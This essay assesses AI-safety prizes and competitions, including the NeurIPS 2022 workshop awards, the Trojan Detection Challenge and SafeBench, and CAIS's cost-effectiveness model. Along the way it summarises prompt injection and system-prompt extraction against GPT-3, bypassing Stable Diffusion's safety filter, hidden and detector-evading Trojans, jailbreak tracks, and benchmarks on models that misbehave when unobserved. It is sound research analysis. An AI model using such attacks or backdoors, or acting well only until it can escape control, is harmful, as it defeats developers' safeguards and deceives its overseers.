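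The organisers may also have wanted to attract newcomers who already worried about AI risk but had never published at a conference. One version of their announcement explained how academic workshops operate, including that researchers submit papers and present them if accepted, which machine learning researchers would already know. The workshop gave these newcomers a way into academic research, and they would have found the x-risk analysis easier than the rest of the submission.

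### The ECCV prizes

The three prizes at ECCV in October covered a narrower subject and had no separate prize money for analyses. They totalled $30,000, which would be $10,000 a paper if the organisers split it evenly, twice the average best-paper award at NeurIPS.

CAIS describes the prizes as awards for studying robustness to threats beyond "small l_p perturbations". In most robustness research at the time, the attacker could change an image only slightly. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the rule is that

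‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

where the left side is a measure of the total change and ε is a small limit. With p = ∞, for example, no pixel may change by more than ε. This gives researchers a clear mathematical problem, and everyone can compare results on it. Real attackers don't have to follow the rule. They can put a sticker on a road sign or change an image in a way that anyone can see, and they can use a method that the system's designers never thought of. CAIS wanted papers on attacks of these kinds. The Future Fund, in its description of the grant, similarly said that the winning papers would be more relevant to long-term threats than the usual robustness paper.

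Robustness already had a large research community. Hendrycks and Mazeika scored a dozen safety problems from one to three for importance, neglectedness and tractability, and gave adversarial robustness the top score for importance and the lowest for neglectedness. The ECCV prizes therefore make more sense as an attempt to get existing robustness researchers to work on less artificial attacks than as a way to find new ones. If that worked, a winner with years of robustness publications could still have changed direction because of the money.

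Some researchers were moving in this direction without a prize. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries* (2021), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, described attacks that alter recognisable features of an image instead of imperceptibly changing its pixels. To find out whether the ECCV prizes added to such work, one would have to compare the winners' papers with their earlier publications. Neither the names of the ECCV winners nor the individual sums seem to be public, so the count below omits all three prizes.

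### The NeurIPS winners who can be identified

The first of the five known winners is a team from Oxford. According to the University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*, Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate wrote a paper on side effects in reinforcement learning, the training of AI systems by trial and error with rewards. A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to avoid knocking over a vase. The team penalised the system according to how far its actions moved the world from the state it would otherwise have been in, using distance measures chosen so that the system could still finish its task.

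The team was well established in AI safety. Skalse had co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization* in 2019, an influential paper on how a trained system might acquire goals its designers did not intend. Skalse and Abate had a second paper at the same workshop, on tasks that no reward can fully express. Griffin may have been new to publishing on safety, but went on to write a paper with Abate in 2024 on using AI systems safely even when they may be trying to evade oversight. Oxford does not say when the team began the winning project.

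Hou and Green, whose X-Risk Sheet appears above, are the clearest case of new authors whose work came before the prize. According to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Trusting the Process*, Hou, an undergraduate at Santa Clara University, began the research on a student fellowship in 2021–22. Her mentor was Green, who directed the centre's work on technology ethics. They spent the first months reading and discussing possible topics, including content moderation, before settling on alignment. *A Multilevel Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (Hou and Green, 2022) had already set out the four levels in a version dated July.

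Hou's account suggests that she and Green sent the paper to the workshop because Green proposed it, though the prize could also have influenced them. Hou had doubts about submitting an ethics paper to a leading machine learning conference. She describes her pleasure at being accepted, the conversations at her online poster, and the award as "affirmation for the significance of our work". Such encouragement may matter more to a student than $5,000, and the centre's article doesn't mention money.

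Hou did continue. Fetty (2023), in *Ethical Implications in the Development of AI*, reports on a lecture Hou gave about alignment to postdoctoral fellows in New York, and ML Anthology's *Hou, Betty Li* lists a 2024 workshop paper on how language models can mislead the people they are helping. But by the time of the award, she was already a first-year doctoral student in computer science at New York University, funded by the university and the National Science Foundation. The award can't have caused her to start the doctorate, although it might have influenced what she chose to study there.

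AE Studio is the team that the prize most plausibly attracted. The company builds software for clients, and it won for *Ignore Previous Prompt* (2022), by its employees Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro. They tested two attacks on GPT-3, then one of OpenAI's main language models. In the first, an attacker adds text that makes the model do something other than its assigned task. In the second, the attacker gets the model to reveal a developer's private instructions. Perez and Ribeiro found that people with little technical skill could carry out both attacks.

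Neither author has any known earlier publication on AI safety, and AE Studio does not say when they began working on it or whether the prize played a part. The company builds products on language models, so it had its own reasons to find out how easily people could misuse them. It also had a commercial reason to publish, and its blog post ends by inviting readers to hire it. But in the same post, the company describes existential risk from AI as part of its mission and says it may contribute to neglected ways of reducing that risk. The award, the research itself and the arrival of ChatGPT a few days before the workshop could each have contributed to the company's interest in existential risk.

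A fourth award went to Javier Rando, Daniel Paleka, David Lindner, Lennart Heim and Florian Tramèr, most of them at ETH Zurich. They examined the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text. The filter converts each image into a list of numbers and compares it with stored lists for 17 forbidden concepts. If the match is too close, the program blacks out the image. The team worked out what the concepts were and found the filter easy to get around. They argued that companies should document such measures openly so that outsiders can help improve them.

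This is the only one of the five projects that certainly started after the prize announcement, because Stability AI did not release Stable Diffusion until late August. The team posted its paper in October. It had only a few weeks before the deadline, so experienced researchers could produce a winning paper in that time. But the release of a hugely popular program with an undocumented filter was reason enough for security researchers to examine it, even without a prize. The team also had experience with the subject. Rando had already published on detecting attacks on language models, and Lindner on inferring what people want from the state of their surroundings, which is a problem in alignment.

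The fifth winner was probably *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, by Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, which was on the workshop's programme. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists an ML Safety Workshop best-paper award in its profile *Stephen Casper (Cas)* but does not name the paper. AE Studio mentions MIT among the winners, and Casper was then a doctoral student there. A copy/paste attack inserts one ordinary picture into another to make a network misclassify the result, and the MIT team automated the search for pictures that work.

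Casper already had research experience before the 2022 paper, and it seems unlikely that this career depended on a workshop prize. The 2021 paper on feature-level attacks had included copy/paste attacks, which people designed with the help of computer-generated examples, and the 2022 paper continued that research. SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025), a profile for a Singapore conference on AI, mentions previous work at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research group at Berkeley, and a fellowship from the Future of Life Institute. Casper later worked at the UK's AI Security Institute and is now an assistant professor at Harvard.

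In 2023 the prize winners Rando, Lindner, Casper and Hadfield-Menell worked with many others on a long review of the problems with training AI on human feedback. They may have met through the workshop, but AI safety was a small enough field that they could easily have met some other way.

### Counting the newcomers

| Winning team | Earlier work on AI safety | Project began before 26 July | Later work on AI safety |
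|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| Santa Clara | None known | Yes | Yes (Hou) |
| AE Studio | None known | Unknown | Stated interest by the company |
| ETH Zurich and others | Yes | No | Yes |
| MIT (probable) | Yes | Continued a 2021 project | Yes |

Two of the five teams were therefore new to publishing on AI safety, or one if Green's work on technology ethics counts as experience in the field. The share of newcomers could be higher if counted by person, since an experienced team may include a student on a first safety paper.

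Five of the ten winning papers are unidentified. AE Studio lists DeepMind, Berkeley and Stuart Russell among the other winners. Russell had been writing about the dangers of advanced AI for years and is not an author of any of the five known papers, so at least one of the unidentified teams was not new. Between two and six of the ten teams were therefore newcomers.

The true figure is probably towards the lower end, because a search that relies on what winners publish about themselves tends to find outsiders first. Two of the five awards came to light because the two newcomers, a small ethics centre and a software company, wrote about them at length. Organisations like these have more reason to announce a workshop award than DeepMind, which wins many awards.

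In this group, only AE Studio could have been both new to the field and prompted by the prize, and there is no direct evidence that the prize prompted its work. Hou and Green were also new but had begun long before the announcement. The ETH team, which already knew the field, began after the announcement.

The cost formula from the first section gives a rough estimate of the cost of each additional winning paper. Suppose AE Studio's paper was the only one of the five that depended on the prize, and the same proportion of the other five winners did. Then s, the share of winners who would have written the same paper anyway, is 0.8, and each additional winning paper cost $50,000 / (10 × 0.2) = $25,000. If the ETH paper also depended on the prize, the cost falls to $12,500. If neither did, the best-paper awards produced no additional winning papers.

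More than 90 accepted papers did not win a best-paper award, and some of their authors may have written them in the hope of winning one. The workshop's programme is public, so someone could look up what each author published before and after 2022. That would give a much better count of newcomers than looking at ten winners, but finding out how many authors had noticed the prizes before they started writing would still require a survey.

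## Competitions: who entered and who won

Competition organisers can count entrants as well as winners. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, held at NeurIPS in the same year as the paper prizes, 193 teams signed up, 70 submitted at least one entry and seven won all the main prizes. Three of the seven came from university groups that already published on the topic. A fourth came from a trading firm and had no known record in the subject.

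### The Trojan Detection Challenge

A Trojan is behaviour that stays hidden in a neural network until a certain trigger appears. For example, an attacker can train a network that reads handwritten digits so that a small patch of black and white dots makes it answer "8" whatever the digit is. Without the patch the network reads digits normally, so someone who downloads and tests it will probably notice nothing wrong.

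On the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) website, the organisers describe a future AI system that behaves well until it has enough power to escape human control. They consider Trojans the closest existing equivalent. Contestants didn't have to share this concern, because a server scored their entries and they didn't have to write an x-risk analysis.

As Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues explain in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2023), the organisers trained 8,000 networks and set five tasks, which they called tracks:

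- Detection: say which networks contain a Trojan. Contestants had 1,000 labelled networks to learn from and another 1,000 for the final test.
- Target label prediction: given a network with a Trojan, work out which answer the trigger produces ("8" in the example).
- Trigger synthesis: work out where the patch goes and what shape it has.
- Evasive Trojans: play the attacker and build 200 networks whose Trojans work at least 97 percent of the time but escape existing detectors.
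- Final round: find the Trojans among 1,000 new networks, which the organisers built with one of the best methods from the evasive track.

The organisers announced in advance how they would divide the $50,000 from Open Philanthropy, in the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Prizes* (2022).

| Track | Prizes for the top three | Top three teams | Best score | Best score by an existing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
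| Detection | $10,000, $5,000, $2,000 | Exness, QCRI, HRI | 99.98 | 73.7 |
| Target label prediction | $5,000, $2,000, $1,000 | HRI, PurdueRutgers, Exness | 98.6 | 55.7 |
| Trigger synthesis | $5,000, $2,000, $1,000 | HRI, PurdueRutgers, Exness | 28.4 | 6.6 |
| Evasive Trojans (lower is better) | $5,000, $2,000, $1,000 | Di Tang, NJUST, HRI | 49.3 | 73.9 |
| Final round | $3,000, $1,000, $500 | Di Tang and IUB (tied), Exness | 100 | 60.3 |

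The detection scores are AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen network with a Trojan a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50 percent. The best existing detector ranked more than a quarter of such pairs wrongly, while the winning team ranked about one in 5,000 wrongly. Target label prediction uses the percentage of correct answers, and trigger synthesis uses the overlap between the predicted patch and the real one.

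The evasive track shows a danger of paying people to improve a score. Two of its detectors were fixed in advance, and contestants could improve their score by designing Trojans that pushed these detectors below 50 percent. A defender could catch such Trojans by reversing the detector's verdict. Mazeika and colleagues noticed the flaw, but after allowing for it, they found that the winning Trojans were still harder to detect than their own.

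### How the organisers tried to widen entry

A competition is easier for an outsider to enter than a paper workshop, because the organisers have already chosen the problem and prepared the data. These organisers also supplied a starter kit with working code. Contestants had about fourteen weeks between the release of the data on 18 July and the main deadline on 22 October, compared with nine weeks for the paper prizes. That was enough time for someone new to Trojans to read the literature and try several ideas.

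The organisers also tried to limit the advantage of well-equipped laboratories. They banned contestants from training extra networks from scratch, and offered $100 in computing credits to student teams that could not otherwise take part. In each track of the main round, the best team using these credits could win $500 if it beat the existing methods. The organisers offered another $500 in three of the tracks for the best method that needed fewer than 50 training networks.

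These were small sums, and $100 may not have covered much computing. Pavel Pleskov, a member of the Exness team, said the problem was impossible to solve on a laptop and that running the experiments at home doubled the electricity bill. Mazeika and colleagues don't report how many student teams received credits or whether any of them won the $500 awards, so it is unclear whether the credits attracted any competitive entrants.

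First-place teams also received free NeurIPS registration, a slot for a short talk at the competition's online workshop and an invitation to co-write the paper on the results. Mazeika (2022) announced in *Competition workshop information and free registrations* that people who only wanted to watch could apply for free or cheaper online registration.

The organisers had no way to send money into Russia, so contestants there could win only the talk and the co-authorship.

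### What the entry figures show

Of the 193 teams that signed up, 70 made a total of 1,210 submissions, or about 17 each. Signing up was free, so many of the others may have only been curious, and 70 is a better measure of how many teams worked on the problem.

Not all of those 70 teams worked on every task. CodaLab, the website that hosted the competition, lists 175 participants for the detection track, 72 for target label prediction, 66 for evasive Trojans and 53 for trigger synthesis. Detection had the largest prize and was the most familiar problem, and either could explain its popularity.

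The $50,000 in prize money works out to about $700 for each of the 70 teams that submitted, much the same as for the paper prizes at the NeurIPS workshop. Unlike people who submitted papers, contestants could see their position on a public leaderboard during the competition, so a team that was doing well could tell that its chance of winning was much better than average and had a good reason to continue.

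Many of the 70 teams in the Trojan Detection Challenge would probably have found a similar contest to enter anyway. US government researchers had been running a series of Trojan detection competitions, called TrojAI, since 2019. The IEEE Computer Society (2023), a professional body, gave $25,000 for a competition on removing Trojans, with a first prize of $5,000. This competition had half the money of the Trojan Detection Challenge but drew 44 teams, almost two thirds as many, and 1,706 valid submissions, more than the Challenge received. Bo Li of the University of Illinois helped to run both contests.

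The Trojan Detection Challenge's organisers modified the standard attacks to make them harder to find, because existing detectors often scored above 90 percent on ordinary Trojans and few researchers had studied Trojans designed to avoid detection. Like the ECCV prizes, the competition may have done more to change what existing specialists worked on than to add to their number.

### The seven winning teams

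The seven teams took 15 top-three places, eight of which went to HRI and Exness. Under the published prize schedule, those two won $25,500 of the $45,500 in main prizes.

| Team | Top-three places | Prize money by the schedule | Earlier work on Trojans |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRI | 4 | $13,000 | Unclear |
| Exness | 4 | $12,500 | None known |
| Di Tang | 2 | $5,000, plus a share of $4,000 | Yes |
| PurdueRutgers | 2 | $4,000 | Yes |
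| QCRI | 1 | $5,000 | Unclear |
| NJUST | 1 | $2,000 | Unclear |
| IUB | 1 | A share of $4,000 | Yes |

The $4,000 is the first and second prize of the final round combined. Di Tang and IUB both scored 100, and the programme in NeurIPS's *Descriptions of winning methods* (2022) lists two first-place teams for that round. Di Tang may not have been able to collect the money, because the rules barred the winner of the evasive track from winning a prize in the final round. The organisers had planned to build the final networks with that winner's method. Di Tang won the track, but the organisers used the method of the NJUST team, which came second.

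#### Teams that already worked on Trojans

Di Tang had published a paper on detecting Trojans at a leading security conference in 2021, which *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (2022) cites. Zihao Wang, the known member of the team IUB (Indiana University Bloomington), was in the same research group as Tang by January 2023, when Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023) released *Gradient Shaping*, a paper on making Trojans harder to find. So the two teams that tied for first place in the final round probably came from one laboratory.

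*Gradient Shaping* appeared about two months after the competition ended and cites it as evidence that one common way of detecting Trojans works well. The group may have learned something from taking part, but it was already publishing on Trojans in 2021 and would very likely still have been doing so in 2023 without the competition.

PurdueRutgers also had plenty of experience. Its entries combined two published detectors, both of which Guanhong Tao of Purdue co-wrote. Tao had also helped create one of the detectors that the organisers used as a baseline. A systems security group at Rutgers shared the code for Wang et al. (2022), *Rethinking the Reverse-Engineering of Trojan Triggers*, a paper at the same NeurIPS.

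Together, these three teams took five of the 15 places and $13,000.

#### The team from a trading firm

The team from Exness, an online trading company, consisted of Pleskov, who built models to catch fraud, and two colleagues, Nikita Benkovich and Roman Smirnov. Pleskov had competed for three years on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. In Exness' *What stands behind winning the Trojan Detection Challenge featured on the NeurIPS* (2022), he describes how the three chose and approached the competition. His account is the most direct evidence from any of the 2022 winners about why they took part.

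Pleskov calls the prize "a strong motivator", and says the team assessed beforehand how interesting and difficult the competition was, how strong the opposition was and how much computing power they would need. Pleskov and Benkovich had also been trying for several years to win a NeurIPS competition and present their work there. They wanted to show what their company could do, and security was relevant to their jobs. Exness gave them one working day a week for the competition, and they also spent most of their free time on it.

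Their winnings come to a little over $1,000 per person per month over the four months. That is unlikely to be much for people with their skills, so the prize was probably one attraction among several. Pleskov discusses the dangers of poisoned training data and self-driving cars that misread stop signs, but does not mention AI systems deceiving their makers, which was an important reason for holding the competition.

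The Exness team won with a simple method. They calculated a few summary statistics for the numbers stored in each layer of a network, combined them, and trained a basic model to tell networks with Trojans from clean ones. Mazeika and colleagues were surprised that this worked so well, since subtle changes should be hard to spot among so many numbers. Others had already tried detecting Trojans from a network's stored numbers, but the Exness team beat everyone who had studied the problem for longer.

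The team was new to the subject, the prize helped to attract them, and they contributed something useful. Of all the 2022 winners, including those who won for papers, they are the clearest example of a prize working as the funder hoped. All three also co-authored the competition paper, and Pleskov joined several of the organisers on a related paper about evasive Trojans in 2023. None of the three is known to have done later research on Trojans. They entered competitions regularly, and without this one they would probably have entered another on a different subject.

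#### Teams with unclear records

HRI won the most money, but little is known about its members. The paper by Mazeika and colleagues has 19 authors, 11 of whom are listed as organisers on the competition's NeurIPS page. Of the remaining eight, three are from Exness, and Di Tang, Zihao Wang and Yao Tang belong to the teams Di Tang, IUB and NJUST. At least one of the other two, Qi Yao and Jian Tian, was probably on the HRI team. Both gave personal email addresses, which don't reveal where they worked.

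NJUST is Nanjing University of Science and Technology, and QCRI is presumably the Qatar Computing Research Institute. Pleskov describes the other winners as mostly scientists from China and the Middle East. They could have been either specialists in Trojans or machine learning researchers new to the subject. These three teams won $20,000, the largest share of the main prizes, so newcomers could have received anywhere from about a quarter to 70 percent of the money.

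### The 2023 competition

The organisers ran the competition again in 2023 with a smaller prize pool of $30,000 and changed the subject from image classifiers to large language models. In one track, contestants looked for the triggers of Trojans hidden in a language model. In the other, they tried to get a model to produce harmful text that its developers had trained it to refuse. Each track had a version with a smaller model, which NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) describes as a way to broaden participation.

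Sign-ups held steady or rose. CodaLab lists 188 participants for the smaller-model version of the Trojan track and 121 for the larger-model version. For the other track, it lists 179 for the smaller-model version and 128 for the larger. In 2022, only the detection track had more than 72 participants.

The 40 percent cut in prize money therefore didn't put people off, but this is not good evidence that prize size doesn't matter. ChatGPT had come out between the two competitions, and far more people wanted to work on language models than on classifiers of road signs. The second competition could also build on the first one's reputation. If there had been less interest in the new subject, the smaller prize pool might have attracted fewer people.

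Sign-ups are also a poor guide to how many teams competed to the end. In *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*, Anshuman Suri reports finishing ninth of 26 in the smaller-model version of the Trojan track and seventh of 16 in the larger-model version. There was only about one ranked team for every seven participants who had signed up.

Suri researched privacy and security in machine learning, a related subject. Suri found the competition fun and learned more about Trojans and about bypassing language models' safety training. There may have been dozens of contestants like Suri in both years.

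Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar came first in the smaller-model version of the Trojan track and second in the larger-model version, as they describe in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (2024). A month after the workshop, they were still investigating questions that had come up during the competition. This is a better sign of lasting interest than their leaderboard places, though a month is not very long.

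### From entries to research careers

Entry records show that people worked on a problem while there was a prize for it, but not whether they continued afterwards. The obvious way to find out is to look up what they published next, but this is flawed for the winners because the organisers invited every first-place team to co-write a paper. These teams would have a publication on Trojans even if they did no further work on the subject.

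A fairer test would leave out the organisers' own papers and compare what the members of all 70 submitting teams published before and after the 2022 competition. Only the organisers are likely to have the full list of names. They collected the names and affiliations of winning teams as a condition of paying them. They could also have asked every team at registration whether its members had worked on the subject before, which would have given a much better count of newcomers than any of the published figures.

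Such a count could include newcomers who would have started studying Trojans without the competition, since research on the subject was already growing.

Competitions can also influence research through their data. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested a new detector on the networks from the 2022 competition. The detector sorts the numbers in each part of a network by size, then uses a simple weighted sum to separate networks with Trojans from clean ones. It scored between 0.87 and 1.0 on the competition's four types of network, where 0.5 is chance. The detector continues the line of work that had been successful for the Exness team.

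IARPA, the US intelligence research agency behind TrojAI, funded that study, and Huster had published on the subject in 2021. So the competition was useful to people who already studied Trojans, and its data would have been just as useful to them without any newcomers. The 2023 competition likewise led to at least one further paper, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024).

The Anti-BAD Challenge, a more recent competition on defending models against Trojans, announced its results in February 2026. None of its top three teams shares a name with a 2022 winner, but teams can easily change names, so this is weak evidence about whether the same people are still active.

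### SafeBench

In March 2024, CAIS opened SafeBench, a $250,000 competition for new benchmarks. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that funds scientific research, provided the money. SafeBench was not part of a conference or workshop, but CAIS had also run the 2022 prizes, and SafeBench's design avoided some of their weaknesses.

The main difference was how much time entrants had. The Center for AI Safety accepted entries for eleven months, from 25 March 2024 to 25 February 2025, so a team could have read the announcement and then designed and built a benchmark from scratch. The competition excluded any benchmark released before the opening date.

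However, the rule depended on the release date, and many teams must have had a partly built benchmark in March 2024. They could finish it as planned, publish the paper and enter it in the competition, which made SafeBench a recognition prize for them.

The competition attracted nearly 100 submissions, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, so the prize money averaged about $2,500 per submission. This is more than three times the average for the Trojan Detection Challenge, but building a good benchmark also takes much longer than entering a competition with ready-made data. Four judges, including Hendrycks and Bo Li, chose eight winners. The Center for AI Safety's *Winners* lists each winner's authors, so the prize money per person can be calculated.

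| Benchmark | What it measures | Prize | Authors | Prize per author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Skill at professional-level hacking exercises | $50,000 | 27 | $1,850 |
| AgentDojo | Whether AI agents resist malicious instructions hidden in data | $50,000 | 6 | $8,330 |
| BackdoorLLM | Trojans in language models | $50,000 | 5 | $10,000 |
| CVE-Bench | Ability to exploit real flaws in web applications | $20,000 | 16 | $1,250 |
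| JailBreakV | Resistance to harmful requests made with text and images | $20,000 | 5 | $4,000 |
| Poser | Methods for catching models that misbehave only when unobserved | $20,000 | 3 | $6,670 |
| SAD | How much a language model knows about itself and its situation | $20,000 | 9 | $2,220 |
| BioLP-bench | Ability to find mistakes in laboratory instructions | $20,000 | 1 | $20,000 |

At least four of the eight teams included people who had already published on AI safety or on attacks against AI systems. Florian Tramèr, of AgentDojo, had won a best-paper award at the 2022 NeurIPS workshop for the work on Stable Diffusion's safety filter. Kaivalya Hariharan, of SAD, had co-written the copy/paste paper that probably won another. Yige Li and Xingjun Ma, of BackdoorLLM, had published a method for removing Trojans in 2021. Xiaogeng Liu, of JailBreakV, had written a paper in 2023 on getting past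 the safety training of language models.

The same people won money from CAIS-run prizes two or three years apart. Good researchers in a small field tend to win its prizes, which is a simpler explanation than the 2022 awards encouraging them to stay in the field. Both Tramèr's team and the copy/paste team had relevant experience before they won.

A prize may have little to do with the work it rewards, as the AgentDojo benchmark shows. In *Invariant Research wins first prize of Center for AI Safety competition* (2025), Invariant Labs describes the benchmark as part of its joint research with ETH Zurich. The company sold security for AI agents, so it had a business reason to measure how easily attackers could manipulate them. The partners released AgentDojo in 2024, well before the winners were announced, and might well have built it without any prize.

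The money is more likely to have made a difference to the smallest teams. Igor Ivanov, who wrote BioLP-bench alone, won $20,000, which could pay for several months of independent work. Poser, which CAIS singled out along with SAD as an unusual idea, had three authors. Cybench had 27 authors and won $50,000. An equal share would have been less than $2,000 each, and none of them could have counted on it when they began.

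CAIS reported that robustness was the most popular category among the submissions. Robustness was already a well-established field, so most of these entries probably came from people already working in it. The best place to look for newcomers would be among the more than 90 teams that worked on a benchmark and won nothing, but CAIS has not published their names.

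## The Center for AI Safety's estimate of what the money bought

Seven months after the NeurIPS workshop, CAIS published an estimate of how much safety research the workshop and the Trojan Detection Challenge would lead to. CAIS put the workshop's benefit at 360 quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs, for $110,000. It also estimated that the same workshop with a quarter of the prize money would have produced 250 QARYs, so the other three-quarters of the prize money added only 110.

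Both figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023). Field-building means getting more people to work on a subject. CAIS modelled each event as if it had not happened yet, but chose many of the inputs after seeing how the events went.

### How CAIS measures the benefit

One QARY is a year of research, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, by a person who:

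- works as a research scientist;
- has average ability for a machine learning researcher;
- studies a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness;
- is at the most productive point of a career;
- does the work now instead of later;
- stays in AI.

CAIS adjusts the figure up or down for anyone who differs from this baseline. The adjustment for relevance is 1 for robustness, 10 for research on Trojans, and 100 for research on power aversion, which aims to stop AI systems from seeking power. A year of an average scientist's work on Trojans therefore counts as 10 QARYs. These weights are CAIS's judgements, and someone with a different view of AI risk could reverse them.

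The total for one participant is

QARYs = S × A × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) · r(t) · p(t) · d(t) · s(t) dt

where t is the number of years since the event. S is the weight for the type of researcher and A is ability. Inside the integral, h is the amount of research the person does, r its relevance, p productivity compared with the person's peak, d the discount for later work, and s the probability that the person is still in AI. CAIS calculates this once with the event and once without it. The difference is the counterfactual effect on that participant.

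CAIS illustrates the formula with a hypothetical $100,000 programme for 100 average scientists, who each work at full productivity for 60 years. Without the programme, they would all study subjects irrelevant to safety. With it, each has a 1 percent chance of studying robustness instead. The gain is 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 QARYs per scientist, or 60 QARYs for the group, which is 600 QARYs per $1 million. On average, only one of the 100 scientists changes subject, and that person's 60-year career accounts for the whole benefit.

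### The workshop's estimate in four stages

CAIS starts from this example and replaces its assumptions one group at a time. The table shows the running total in QARYs after each stage.

| Stage | NeurIPS workshop | Trojan competition | Social event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual costs and numbers of participants | 340 | 120 | 180 |
| Type of researcher | 710 | 45 | 400 |
| Relevance of their research | 5,200 | 360 | 2,100 |
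| Productivity, leaving AI, and discounting | 360 | 26 | 150 |

At the first stage each participant still gains 0.6 QARYs, so a total of 340 QARYs implies about 570 participants. Some were authors competing for prizes, and others only watched. CAIS counted anyone who watched at least one complete presentation.

A larger prize attracts more authors, but each extra author lowers everyone's expected prize, which puts some people off. CAIS finds the number of authors, N, by solving N = f(M / N), where M is the prize money and f gives the number of people who would enter for a given expected prize. The number of people who only watch depends on the budget for the event itself, which was just $520 because the workshop was online.

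The workshop's total then doubles because CAIS counts a professor as ten scientists. Engineers and PhD students each count as a tenth of a scientist, but a student's expected value rises to 0.67 after graduation because some students become scientists or professors. The average workshop participant counts as about 2.1 scientists, roughly the average for a group of 15 professors and 85 recent graduates. The same weighting cuts the Trojan competition's total by more than half because it attracted many more engineers.

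CAIS gives no reason for choosing ten. Professors set the direction for their students, so a professor's change of subject could be worth a great deal. But professors have grants, students and a reputation tied to their present subject, and might be harder to persuade. In the competition's estimate, CAIS assumes they shift as much of their research as students do.

The third stage raises the total more than sevenfold. CAIS leaves everyone's ability at average, since none of the events was selective, and replaces the 1 percent chance in the example with an estimate of how far participants' research would really shift. Its worked example is the Trojan competition. It believed that half of the scientists, professors and PhD students who entered were already working on relevant Trojan research, with a relevance of 10, while the other half worked on subjects with a relevance of 0.1. The average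 is 5.05. Afterwards, 2 percent of research moves to Trojans, and the average rises to 5.15. (The sum works if the 2 percent applies to the half who were not already studying Trojans.)

For the workshop, the increase from 710 to 5,200 implies that relevance rose by about 0.07 on average. As CAIS points out about the competition, a small average change could mean that everyone's research shifts slightly or that one or two people change subject completely.

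The last stage removes most of this gain. CAIS values research 20 percent less for each year it lies in the future, so work done t years from now has a weight of 0.8ᵗ, and a 60-year career is worth about 4.5 years of present work. The discount alone would cut the total by a factor of 13. The actual cut is about 14, so productivity and people leaving AI make little difference.

Put together, the workshop's estimate is roughly

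570 participants × 2.1 scientists each × 0.073 in added relevance × 4.15 years ≈ 360 QARYs

Only the number of participants could have been counted at the time. The other parts of the estimate are judgements or forecasts. On CAIS's weights, a single professor who moved from an irrelevant subject to power aversion would produce 360 QARYs in a little over four months, so the result does not mean 360 people doing safety research for a year.

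### Comparison with paying researchers directly

CAIS set the three events beside two imaginary variations and two ways of funding researchers directly.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS ML Safety Social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Imaginary: workshop with less prize money | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
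| Imaginary: competition on power aversion | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| One scientist working on Trojans for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| One PhD student working on Trojans for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The workshop appears about 19 times as cost-effective as paying a scientist, mainly because it costs around $200 per person, compared with $500,000 for the scientist. In other respects, CAIS made assumptions that favored direct funding, namely that the funded scientist and student had ten times the average ability and would otherwise have done nothing relevant to safety.

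The estimate is much less favorable to the PhD student after the funding ends. It assumes that the workshop's participants go on doing slightly more relevant research for many years, but that the student produces no benefit after five years. A student who has spent a doctorate on Trojans is surely more likely to continue than someone who attended a one-day workshop. If the student carried on after graduating, the benefit would rise from 8.7 to roughly 100 QARYs, before allowing for the chance of leaving AI. That is about 400 QARYs per $1 million, level with the Trojan competition but still far below the workshop.

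CAIS also applied the method to ML Safety Scholars, its summer course for undergraduates, and estimated that it produced 6.4 QARYs for $330,000. That is 19 per $1 million, less than a hundredth of the workshop's figure, even though the course spent weeks teaching people about safety. Students will do most of their research years later, so the model discounts it heavily. The model strongly favours anything that reaches many senior researchers at low cost, provided that each of them does change a little.

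### What the last $75,000 bought

The most useful way to judge the prizes is to compare the real workshop with the cheaper version, which CAIS kept the same except for removing $75,000 of the $100,000 in prize money.

| Spending | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| First $35,000, including $25,000 in prizes | 250 | about 7,000 |
| Next $75,000, all prizes | 110 | about 1,470 |
| Whole workshop | 360 | about 3,300 |

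The first $35,000 bought QARYs at about $140 each, and the last $75,000, which was extra prize money, bought them at about $680 each. The workshop's overall figure of 3,300 QARYs per million dollars combines the two rates. CAIS rounded its totals, so the extra prize money could have added between 100 and 120 QARYs, but this barely affects the comparison.

According to the model, spending the extra $75,000 on prizes was still better than spending it on the Trojan competition or a scientist's salary. It was much worse than funding a competition on power aversion, which CAIS thought would produce 490 QARYs for $50,000.

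The extra money works by attracting more authors. CAIS expected that taking part, including writing an x-risk analysis, would slightly shift these authors' later research, but it did not expect them to study anything much more relevant for their workshop papers. So even the organiser did not count on the prizes to pay for new safety research in time for the workshop, which is consistent with the short deadline and with some winners' projects already being under way.

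It is hard to know how many authors a smaller prize would have deterred. CAIS chose the function f "very informally" to match survey answers about attendance at the real budget, and relied on intuition for other budgets. It told readers to be sceptical of estimates for any other budget, which include the one for the cheaper workshop. That estimate may also be too favourable to the cheaper workshop because CAIS changed only the number of participants. Half of the $100,000 was for x-risk analyses, and if a smaller prize had led fewer authors to write one, each author's later research might have shifted less.

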